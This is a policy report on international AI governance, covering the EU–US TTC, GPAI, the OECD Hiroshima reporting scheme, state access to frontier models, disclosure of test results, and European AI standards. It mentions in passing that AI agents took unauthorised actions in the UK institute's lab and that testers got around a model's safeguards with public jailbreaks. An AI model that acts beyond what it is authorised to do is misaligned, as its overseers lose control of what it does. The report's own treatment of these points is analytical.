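The EU–US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) had only two members, so unlike the UN panel, it could not go ahead without the American government. It published a list of AI terms but apparently never built the shared tools its members had planned, and it seems not to have met since April 2024. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which 15 members founded in 2020, struggled to produce anything useful. In 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies. OECD staff also run a reporting scheme for AI companies that came out of the G7's Hiroshima Process. The scheme is still growing, but it is hard to find anyone who relies on the reports.

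### A roadmap without dates

EU and US leaders launched the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in June 2021 with ten working groups, and AI was one topic among many. The *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, dated 1 December 2022, set out the council's plans for AI. Experts from both sides would agree on definitions of terms such as "risk" and "bias", set criteria for judging test methods, and collect suitable methods in a public online hub. An evaluator could have looked there for, say, a way to measure whether hiring software treats men and women equally.

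The United States and the EU had made some progress by the end of May 2023, which they reported in the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023). The table shows how far they eventually got.

| Plan of December 2022 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Three expert groups | Launched by May 2023 |
| Shared terms | 65 terms in May 2023, with 13 more and 24 revisions in April 2024 |
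| Survey of each side's role in international AI standards | Reported in May 2023 |
| Public hub of metrics and methods | No sign of one |
| Tracker of existing and emerging AI risks | No sign of one |
| Joint benchmarks and evaluations | No sign of any |

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* is a usable output, because someone drafting a standard or a contract can copy a definition from it. Six experts, three of them from NIST, wrote the second edition after outsiders had sent in 34 contributions. The experts treat the lack of comments on 24 of the original 65 terms as evidence of "an emerging consensus", but with only 34 contributions, it could just as well mean that nobody cared much about those terms. They also set some terms aside as "pending" because laws and official documents had not yet fixed their meaning. Joint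 definitions would arguably have helped most with those pending terms.

The plans for the tools were much looser. The roadmap has no budget, and its only timescales are "short-term" and "long-term". Officials told outside groups in 2023 that the "TTC will not produce standards" and that the hub was for the longer term, according to the European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1* (2023). The choice of metrics for the hub would not have bound either side's regulators, so a company that used one could not have been sure that it complied with the EU's AI Act.

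The ministers held their last known meeting in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. According to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the EU's AI Office and the American institute would help carry out the roadmap by starting a dialogue on topics such as benchmarks. The ministers reported no criteria for choosing tools, although setting them had been a short-term task. They left the council's future open until after that year's elections.

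Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In March, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) thought the Trade and Technology Council would most likely lapse without anyone formally abolishing it. Its analysis, *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), notes that at least one scheduled meeting had not taken place.

The change of government is a good explanation for why the work didn't resume, but a weaker one for the missing tools, because the government that had agreed to the roadmap stayed in office for another two years. Admittedly, the roadmap was only 16 months old at the time of the Leuven meeting, and the Network needed 20 months to produce one guide. But the Network's members had a draft to build on, while nobody seems to have published even an outline of the hub.

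### The partnership that ran out of time

*A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, blames the troubles of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) on its structure, budget and mission. According to the commentary, GPAI began as a Canadian and French plan for an international panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States joined only in 2020, partly to shape the new body and build a coalition that would isolate China. It also wanted a name that didn't recall the climate panel.

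Canada and France kept control of most of the substantive work through centres in Montreal and Paris, which organised the expert groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Other members felt little ownership of the results. The arrangement also made fundraising difficult, because governments can rarely give money to another government's centre. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small or voluntary. The resulting uncertainty about funding led to frequent staff turnover.

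Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. By 2024, GPAI's members were contributing €54,000 each to its secretariat, which would have come to about €1.6 million a year if all 29 had paid. The national centres had their own funding, so this was not the whole budget, but the shared part could pay for little.

GPAI's biggest problem was probably disagreement over its mission. Its experts expected to recommend policies to governments, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that policy was a job for officials and wanted the experts to provide practical tools for carrying it out. The experts became frustrated, and Brookings judged that the result was "a dearth of useful outputs". GPAI's clearest success was diplomatic. It nearly doubled its membership in four years.

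The OECD had meanwhile published a definition of an AI system and a scheme for classifying such systems, and was working on ways to track AI incidents. The TTC's experts used the OECD's definition in their own list. GPAI and the OECD shared many member governments, so a lack of political interest can't explain why the OECD produced so much more than GPAI.

The agreement under which the OECD housed GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed, which finally forced GPAI's members to make a decision. According to a note by GPAI (2024), they extended the agreement by six months and considered either moving the secretariat elsewhere or merging with the OECD's AI work. They chose the merger. The note went to ministers on 26 June 2024 with a deadline of 28 June, two days before the hosting agreement expired, and silence counted as approval.

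In early July the OECD (2024) announced the new partnership of 44 countries, which kept the GPAI name. Under the plan, the OECD's core budget would pay for most of the secretariat, and countries that didn't contribute to that budget would pay €20,000 a year. Experts could still run projects outside the agreed programme, but only under a separate brand and without money from the partnership's budget. Approved documents would carry both the OECD and GPAI logos, which makes it hard to tell what GPAI has added since the merger.

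### Sixty reports and few known readers

The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers later that year. They turned to the OECD for a way to monitor the code's use (G7, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). OECD staff tested a questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and opened the reporting scheme on 7 February 2025, 11 months after G7 ministers committed to monitoring. The first version had 39 questions on subjects such as how a company identifies risks and handles incidents.

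Reporting has continued. The table counts the reports on the OECD website up to 30 November 2026.

| | First round | Second round so far |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | February–December 2025 | October–November 2026 |
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| Reports from organisations that took part in the first round | – | 16 |
| Reports from Japan | 9 | 8 |
| Reports from France | 0 | 10 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported both times. Nine organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, have not reported again, though Amazon's first report dates only from October 2025. No reports appeared for nine months in 2026 while the OECD introduced a simpler second version, which separates companies that develop models from those that use them. When the OECD (2026) launched it in May, more than 50 organisations promised to report. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a new report on the website.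 Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those without one, but companies can submit reports at any time.

The OECD's own staff are the best-documented readers of the submissions. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, they analysed the first round in a 2025 report and planned to use submissions received by 1 September 2026 for the next review.

There is little evidence of other readers. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) surveyed 110 people in the AI field and found that only about half were familiar with the scheme. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn and professional mailing lists, so awareness may well be lower among potential readers in general. Even among the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework, fewer than half submitted a report.

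The reports are also awkward to use. In the first round they ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and some companies wrote about particular models while others described company-wide policies. A customer comparing two suppliers might learn that both had privacy policies but not how either removed personal details from its training data. The OECD doesn't check the answers, so Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) call the scheme "voluntary, self-attested and unverified" in *Unmitigated?*.

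Bogen and colleagues say that customers, researchers and policymakers could benefit, but there seems to be no public example of a purchase or a rule that depended on a report. The companies themselves benefit most clearly, because filling in the questionnaire helps them find gaps and clarify who is responsible for what. The questionnaire has therefore reached the top step of the output ladder, since 44 organisations have completed it, but the reports have no documented users outside the OECD yet.

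(Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, which published this assessment, and one of its authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The criticism of large companies' vague answers suggests that this didn't make the assessment especially gentle.)

### What was missing?

The TTC's non-binding nature probably limited its impact, as *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* (Jeanmaire, 2023) argued, but it doesn't explain why the TTC's AI work stopped while the Hiroshima scheme, which is also voluntary, continued. A better explanation is that some outputs need permanent upkeep. Six experts could finish a list of terms and go back to their normal jobs, but a hub of test methods or a tracker of AI risks soon becomes useless if nobody updates it. American agencies and Commission departments ran the TTC's working groups, with no budget for the roadmap. The Hiroshima website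 also needs upkeep, which OECD staff provide.

GPAI faded despite having permanent staff in a secretariat at the OECD for years. Its funding was unreliable, and there was a dispute about what its experts were supposed to produce.

None of the three efforts had a user who needed the output by a certain date. By contrast, the TTC helped bring about common international standards for charging heavy electric vehicles. Manufacturers and charging companies have an obvious reason to want compatible equipment, and standards bodies already existed to write the rules. *Adaptation or Atrophy?* (Brattberg 2024) found that industry had too few opportunities to contribute to the TTC's detailed discussions and was gradually losing interest. That criticism covers the whole council, so it can't show that more industry involvement would have produced the AI hub.

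The lack of a user seems to have limited the value of these efforts more than their lifespan. The Hiroshima scheme has survived with few known readers because governments still support it and the OECD can keep it running. The TTC was more exposed to a change of government. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) noted that Congress had no formal role in approving the TTC's results, and asked whether this limited their durability. A new president could stop sending people to meetings. Brattberg had suggested moving promising work into government agencies, where politicians would find it harder to dismantle. The Network's survival through the change of American government is some evidence for that advice.

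### Did governments mainly want to show unity?

This assumes that governments wanted tools and reports. They may have cared more about showing unity, in which case the lack of a hub mattered little.

The TTC fits this explanation well. Brattberg writes that its creation "signaled a mutual commitment" to put aside the quarrels of Trump's first term, and that regular meetings rebuilt trust between officials. He credits the council with helping the two sides coordinate sanctions on Russia in 2022. Both editions of the terms list came out in time for ministerial meetings, when politicians needed something to announce. A signal of unity loses its purpose when one side no longer wants to send it, which would explain why the council could lapse without a formal ending.

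Some of GPAI's founders had similar motives, and its growing membership achieved part of what they wanted. The Hiroshima Process has a group of supporting governments too, the 57-country Friends Group (as of January 2026). Organisations from 13 of those countries could not report under the scheme because of its eligibility rules, so their governments' membership was largely a gesture of support.

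But governments that wanted only to send a signal did not need to do this much work. The TTC could have declared friendship between its members without collecting comments on the definition of synthetic data, and the G7 could have stopped at the code of conduct. GPAI's members would probably not have spent months redesigning it if a signal was all they wanted. American politicians and companies also complained about too much "talk" and too little "action" at the TTC, according to the Congressional Research Service. A signal is less convincing without results if enough of its audience wants them.

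It seems most likely that governments wanted both political benefits and working tools, but that the political benefits came sooner and took less work. A minister gets credit for a joint roadmap on the day it is announced, but an evaluator benefits only if someone then spends years building and maintaining the tools. The Hiroshima scheme was less vulnerable to this problem because the G7 gave the follow-up to an organisation with its own staff.

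Political attention still matters to the scheme. France hosted the launch of the second version as G7 president in 2026, and ten French organisations have since reported. None reported in the first round, even though that version was also launched in Paris. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so the next round should better show how many companies will report without encouragement from a sympathetic host.

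## Who may see the models, the results and the drafts?

Much technical work on AI safety depends on material that its owners keep private. An institute usually needs a company's agreement to test an unreleased model, and then has to decide which results it can pass to other governments. Standards committees decide who may read their drafts. Secrecy is clearly useful when it makes a company willing to hand over a model. It is harder to justify in standards work, because it shuts out companies that will later have to follow the standard.

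### The tests of 2024

The US institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. That autumn the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1. They gave each company their findings before its model was released and published reports a few weeks later, in November and December.

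Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The two institutes ran separate tests and pooled the results, much like the "complementary testing" that the Network planned but never reached. They also tried to get past Sonnet's safeguards, and the Americans succeeded in most cases with publicly known jailbreaks. Of 40 public hacking puzzles, Sonnet solved 13, o1 solved 18, and the best older model solved 14. The institutes called their findings preliminary and said only that the testing period was limited.

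In these two cases, confidentiality before the release didn't prevent publication afterwards. The reports count as published findings, the second step of the output ladder, and the hacking puzzles were already available for others to reuse.

The American agreements have since changed. On 5 May 2026, CAISI, the American institute's successor, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the US AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with fewer safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

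The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the US government may take part, but NIST mentions no foreign institute. The center has probably gained deeper access than it had in 2024. But it can't publish much about a model whose existence is secret, so outsiders may learn less from 40 evaluations than they did from the first two.

### Who could test Claude Mythos Preview?

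Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the company limited access to selected organisations that could use it to repair their systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 200 organisations eventually had access. The table shows what is publicly known about governments' access.

| Government body | Access to Mythos Preview |
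|---|---|
| US government | Yes, and it worked with Anthropic on testing |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Yes, before the rollout |
| EU AI Office | Talks in spring 2026, but no access at that point |
| Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI | Talks in April, but no direct access |
| Institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea | No public sign of access |

*Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, a press report from before the wider rollout, describes the UK government as the only known entity outside the United States to have gained access, though another government could have tested the model without announcing it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the German agency's conversations gave it some insight into how the model worked. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*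 reports that the head of the EU's AI Office confirmed the office's own talks had not led to access. OpenAI was more forthcoming with the Commission about a different model.

Britain's access produced a report that other countries could read. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. A cybersecurity official in Seoul or Nairobi could use this as a warning, but couldn't check the results or find out how the model would perform against local systems.

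### Access that a government can switch off

Two months later, the US government showed that a company's consent may not be enough. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to let the government preview certain models before any other trusted partner. The scheme is voluntary, but the threshold for which models it covers is classified. On 12 June the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a related model for general use, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it couldn't easily comply any other way, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by RUSI, a London defence think tank.

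*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some of the first testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older preview, but that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not. Two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

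OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. It limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models after government pressure over security, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Even Britain's AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it on 1 September, although the company did give comparable American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was apparently the first major model that a developer had withheld from the institute before launch. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported that the company had declined to submit it. That same month, after long talks, ENISA began testing Mythos 5, which by then was the previous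 version.

Anthropic gave no public reason for the refusal. UK officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist, but a single refusal was weak evidence of a policy, and AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. The Next Web suggested waiting for the next launch. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not receive new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. This would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month, which makes a one-off decision less likely, though both companies could still change course.

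### What this does to a network of ten

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer volunteers it. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that the institute therefore "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Needing developers' goodwill also gives AISI a reason to be careful about what it publishes. In August it reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had taken unauthorised actions in its laboratory, though nothing shows that it lost access to Mythos 5.1 because of that report.

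The EU is the exception among the Network members discussed here, because Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, with outside experts if necessary. These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so it may be of limited help with a model that a company shows only to selected partners elsewhere. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access voluntarily because it is a regulator.

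A joint test of a new model by the Network needs far more than agreement among the institutes. CAISI has agreements with five developers. If all ten members wanted the same, they would need 50 agreements, each with its own rules on who may see the model and the results. An institute with access can't simply invite a colleague from another country to join the test. Since all five developers are American, the US government can end the arrangement for everyone else, as it briefly did in June.

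The Network's joint exercises avoided this problem by using models that were already public, though the institutes still didn't name the models in the third exercise. The July 2026 guide avoided it completely, because writing advice on running tests doesn't require access to an unreleased model. That may partly explain why the members finished a guide but haven't run another joint exercise. The lack of American participation in testing is an equally good explanation, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

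One reason to keep the group small is that each additional tester could leak, and a model that finds thousands of vulnerabilities is more dangerous in careless hands than one that makes mistakes in Telugu. Two strong institutes might also learn most of what ten would. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says that Britain's AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, so even a small group should include Britain, which Anthropic stopped giving access in September.

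The Network could try to negotiate access for all its members at once, but its founding documents aren't binding, and a company would have to trust ten governments with the same model. It would be more realistic for the Network to publish a definition of adequate access, with terms such as how long testers get, whether they see a version without safeguards and what they may publish. RUSI points out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate access" for independent evaluators without defining it. A shared definition wouldn't oblige any company to grant access, but it would give a government with little experience a text to start from. The members could also write it without seeing any secret models.

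### Which results can states pass on?

An institute that has tested a model must also decide how much to disclose, because the details that make a result convincing can be dangerous to share. Canada's institute favours openness in its paper on disclosure, with exceptions for dangerous material.

Suppose an institute finds that a model gives good answers to questions about handling a dangerous virus. It could publish the purpose of the test, the number of questions, the model's settings, the grading method and the uncertainty in the score, while keeping the questions secret. Another government could then judge whether the test was large enough and whether a better prompt might have produced a higher score. Secrecy would also help keep the questions out of models' training data.

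Such withholding can hide errors. In the Network's own exercises, a summary of methods would have hidden both the fault in Singapore's maths score and the wrong file name in the hacking puzzle. If an institute keeps its questions on viruses secret, nobody outside can check the answer key for errors.

A second institute could partly solve this by inspecting the secret material in private and saying publicly whether it agrees. The Canadian approach would fit well with this, but it requires rules between governments on storing and handling sensitive data, and there is no public sign that the Network's members have agreed on any.

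### The encryption warning of December 2026

The governments involved apparently used older channels for a more urgent secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies say they told the US government first.

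The US government then briefed Britain. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that the British cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat. That agency is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service, which has exchanged secrets with its American counterpart since the 1940s. Both sides have cleared staff and secure networks for handling each other's information. The Network has published no arrangements of this kind.

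Secrecy was easy to defend in this case because publishing everything could have helped criminals before anyone had repaired the systems. It also did relatively little harm to other countries. Newer American encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, were already public, so a bank in Singapore could start switching to them without knowing what was wrong with the old ones. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch.

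The British confirmation also gave people a better reason to believe the companies' statement, because it added a second government's opinion. Outsiders couldn't check the statement themselves, and both companies have a commercial interest in making their models look capable. The Canadian approach lacks this kind of private inspection, but Britain could provide it only because Washington chose to share the details.

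The drawback was that only a small group saw the details. Only four of the Network's ten members (the US, the UK, Canada and Australia) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and it isn't known which governments other than Britain's received a briefing. Kenya, for example, may have had to rely on the public statement. That is tolerable when there is a public remedy, such as switching to another standard. If an institute found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, there might be no such remedy, and a government that wasn't briefed would have much less to act on.

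### Standards that are law only when finished

Because drafts of European standards contain no dangerous secrets, the dispute is instead over whether the public may see who writes them and what the writers say to each other.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 5 March 2024 that finished harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. Two non-profits had asked the European Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toys, and the Commission had refused because the texts were under copyright. Michael Veale, a professor at University College London, told Fortuna, in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc’s standards bodies' funding*, that the Commission would have to provide such standards free on request. A full set can otherwise cost hundreds of euros.

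The ruling worried CEN and CENELEC because they partly finance their work by selling standards. They replied that their copyright still stood, so a person who obtained a standard under the ruling might not be free to republish it. The ruling should now cover EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, whose reference the Commission published in October 2026. A small software company could ask the Commission for the text instead of buying it.

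But Veale also said that the ruling didn't deal with AI standards being made "unaccountably and behind closed doors". Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, raised this in a complaint in July 2025. It wanted to know which companies and organisations the members of JTC 21 worked for, and to read the minutes of their meetings. It suspected that large technology companies dominated the work, and that consultants on the committee represented clients they didn't name.

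Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the drafters would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. Deciding how much bias is acceptable in hiring software, for example, is closer to lawmaking than deciding the size of a plug is.

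### The reasons for withholding minutes and names

The Commission had already told the complainant that it couldn't share the minutes widely because of data protection and copyright. In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission added several other reasons:

- CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the bodies that take part, and their code of conduct protects participants' identities and employers.
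- Publishing preparatory documents would harm the two bodies' commercial interests, which EU law on access to documents protects unless there is an overriding public interest.
- The 2024 ruling doesn't apply, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal.
- The Commission didn't hold the documents. They were on the standards bodies' own platform, which lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

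The commercial reason is plausible for the drafts, since people may not buy a standard if a nearly identical draft is free. It is much weaker for a list of employers, since nobody would use one in place of a standard. The last reason is also weaker than it sounds, because five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act and a few colleagues elsewhere could log in to the committee's folders.

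The Commission's interpretation of the ruling is reasonable but untested, and a court could uphold or reject it in another case. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

The Commission also rejected the complainant's suggestion to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude employees of AI companies, whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but members could still be required to disclose them.

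A survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee, which is some evidence against the complaint about who dominates it. But the results are on the standards bodies' online platform, where the public can't examine them, and "independent" could include some of the consultants whose clients the complainant wanted to identify.

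Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviewed their work properly before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions, which the Commission doesn't have to follow.

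### Did closed drafting help?

Closed meetings may help experts to compromise. An engineer who would admit in private that a competitor's method is better might hesitate if the minutes were published online with the company's name. But there is no evidence that closed meetings made JTC 21 faster. The EU's Code of Practice was finished much sooner, even though its drafts were published during the process. Its drafters had other advantages, but the Code at least shows that open drafts don't have to cause long delays.

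The rules probably made the standards harder to use on time. A company with an expert on the committee can follow a draft for years, while one without has to wait for the public enquiry. JTC 21 did more than most committees to narrow this gap, with a website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers, but a company deciding whether to redesign its software needs the text of the draft. The companies without access are likely to be small, since they can least afford to send someone to meetings.

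Secrecy also makes the delays harder to fix. The Commission blames a shortage of expertise, while some members worry more about rushed procedures, such as the exceptional measures of October 2025. Minutes showing how often an objection held up a draft, and how often the group was waiting for someone to write the next version, would help settle which problem was worse.

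## Who does the work, and does staffing decide what gets finished?

Access to a model or a draft is only useful to a body with people who can work on it. In the Network, Britain's institute has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, and the same institutes lead the joint tests and run the models. But size does not reliably predict which work gets finished. The small American institute wrote the draft on which the Network's guide was based, while JTC 21's standards were late even though hundreds of experts took part.

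### London and Washington

The AI Security Institute in London reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports only about 100 employees in total, and £360 million in total government backing.

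In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no timeframe. The money would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, but would increase it by only about a third if spread over five.

Even this institute finds recruiting difficult. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". The phrase suggests they don't plan to stay for a whole career, so the institute may have to keep replacing its experts. Its leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May, but by 30 November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy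 Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors.

The American institute, CAISI, has had a much harder year. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent agency, NIST, then became acting director, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

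By October the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the government was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House. In Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official explained the move by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Critics told ABC News that the government might now alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

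In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. A lack of money is unlikely to explain the sudden stop, since Congress had set the year's funding long before. Staff departures, the lack of a permanent director and political caution are all more plausible reasons, but the government hasn't said why the reports stopped.

In June 2026 a House committee unanimously backed a bill that would give the center a basis in law and $20 million a year until fiscal 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, slightly more than the British institute's current £66 million. Roll Call reports that he withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. If Congress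 keeps the cap, extra money will only partly solve a shortage of these experts.

### Who designed the tests, and who ran them?

For their November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues recorded what each member of the Network did in each joint testing exercise. Ten members and three exercises would make 30 records, but the United States did not take part in the last exercise, which leaves 29. Seven of those list no role, because the pilot's report names only the three institutes that led it. The findings therefore depend on 22 records.

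The study distinguishes design authority, which is deciding what to test and how to grade it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over what the test runs on, including computing power, funding and access to the models. An institute can have some of one and none of the other. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the grading guides. The records don't show that Kenya could have run its own tasks again or changed what counted as a pass.

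The table gives the totals. The last column shows how many authors each institute had on the July 2025 report, which Adan and colleagues estimated from the order of the names.

| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Authors, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| US | 1 | 1 | Did not take part |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 14 |
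| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Of the 14 records of an institute taking part without leading, only five include model runs by that institute. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Canada is a rich country, so national income can't be the whole explanation. In July, the EU AI Office did the opposite of Kenya, running hacking tests that other institutes had designed but contributing no new tasks.

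The author counts suggest the number of people matters somewhat. In July, the six institutes that ran models had nine authors each on average, and the three that didn't had about five. But Australia had more authors than either leader, and Canada had more than twice as many as the EU AI Office. The counts are only a rough measure of effort, because an author may have worked on the report for months or for an afternoon.

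Budgets don't capture whether the staff includes people who speak the language being tested. In July the judge models did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The pilot had already reported results in Swahili and Yoruba without any documented African role in the analysis. A large institute that hires more engineers but no Telugu speakers may still fail to notice that its software misgrades Telugu.

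The study's main weakness is that it relies on published documents. Adan and colleagues note that a report may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so undocumented work may still have happened. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may also have agreed to specialise in languages and analysis. The study gives the United States a small role in the February 2025 exercise but rates the evidence as low, and the Australian government's list of participants doesn't include the United States. The researchers plan to interview participants, which should show whether anyone wanted to run models and couldn't.

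### Should a few institutes lead?

Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to get direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. A decent argument against this is that an institute with a handful of engineers could spend months building a testing platform that Singapore already has. Developers are also more likely to trust an unreleased model to two experienced institutes than to ten.

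A single operator also makes the results easier to compare. Singapore and South Korea got very different scores for the same model after building separate test environments. In the February 2025 exercise, Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages, so differences in software couldn't explain why results varied between languages, although differences between annotators could.

But when only one institute runs a test, its errors can go unnoticed. In the pilot, the fault in Singapore's maths score was discovered because Britain and the United States had run the same questions. If Singapore had worked alone, the Network would probably have published the wrong number.

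Fewer than ten full teams could keep this check, since one institute could build the test and another could rerun part of it. Japan and Australia did something like this in February 2025, when they ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Repeating the Kiswahili part of Singapore's July tests would have taken 312 agent runs, covering 156 tasks on each of two models. A small institute could plausibly manage that if it had access to the models and the platform. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute already has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years. However, the public record shows no dedicated computing power.

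Some of their African cases suggest that the computing need not be expensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed about 20 hours on high-end processors for a study of speech recognition. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries needed only a single ordinary graphics card, but it ran in Barcelona because the African hospitals lacked the expertise and authority to design or analyse it. Tests of AI agents can need far more computing than either study, so the comparison is limited.

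Relying on a few leaders also makes the Network fragile. The United States helped to lead only the pilot, and since then Japan has been the only country besides Britain and Singapore to lead part of an exercise. If Britain or Singapore, the two main leaders, had a year like CAISI's, the Network would have few experienced replacements.

### The volunteers who write Europe's standards

JTC 21 has far more people than any of the institutes. Its May 2025 meeting in Stavanger, Norway, brought together more than 300 experts from 24 countries, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). More than 1,000 other specialists belonged to national mirror committees, which follow the European work and prepare their country's position on it.

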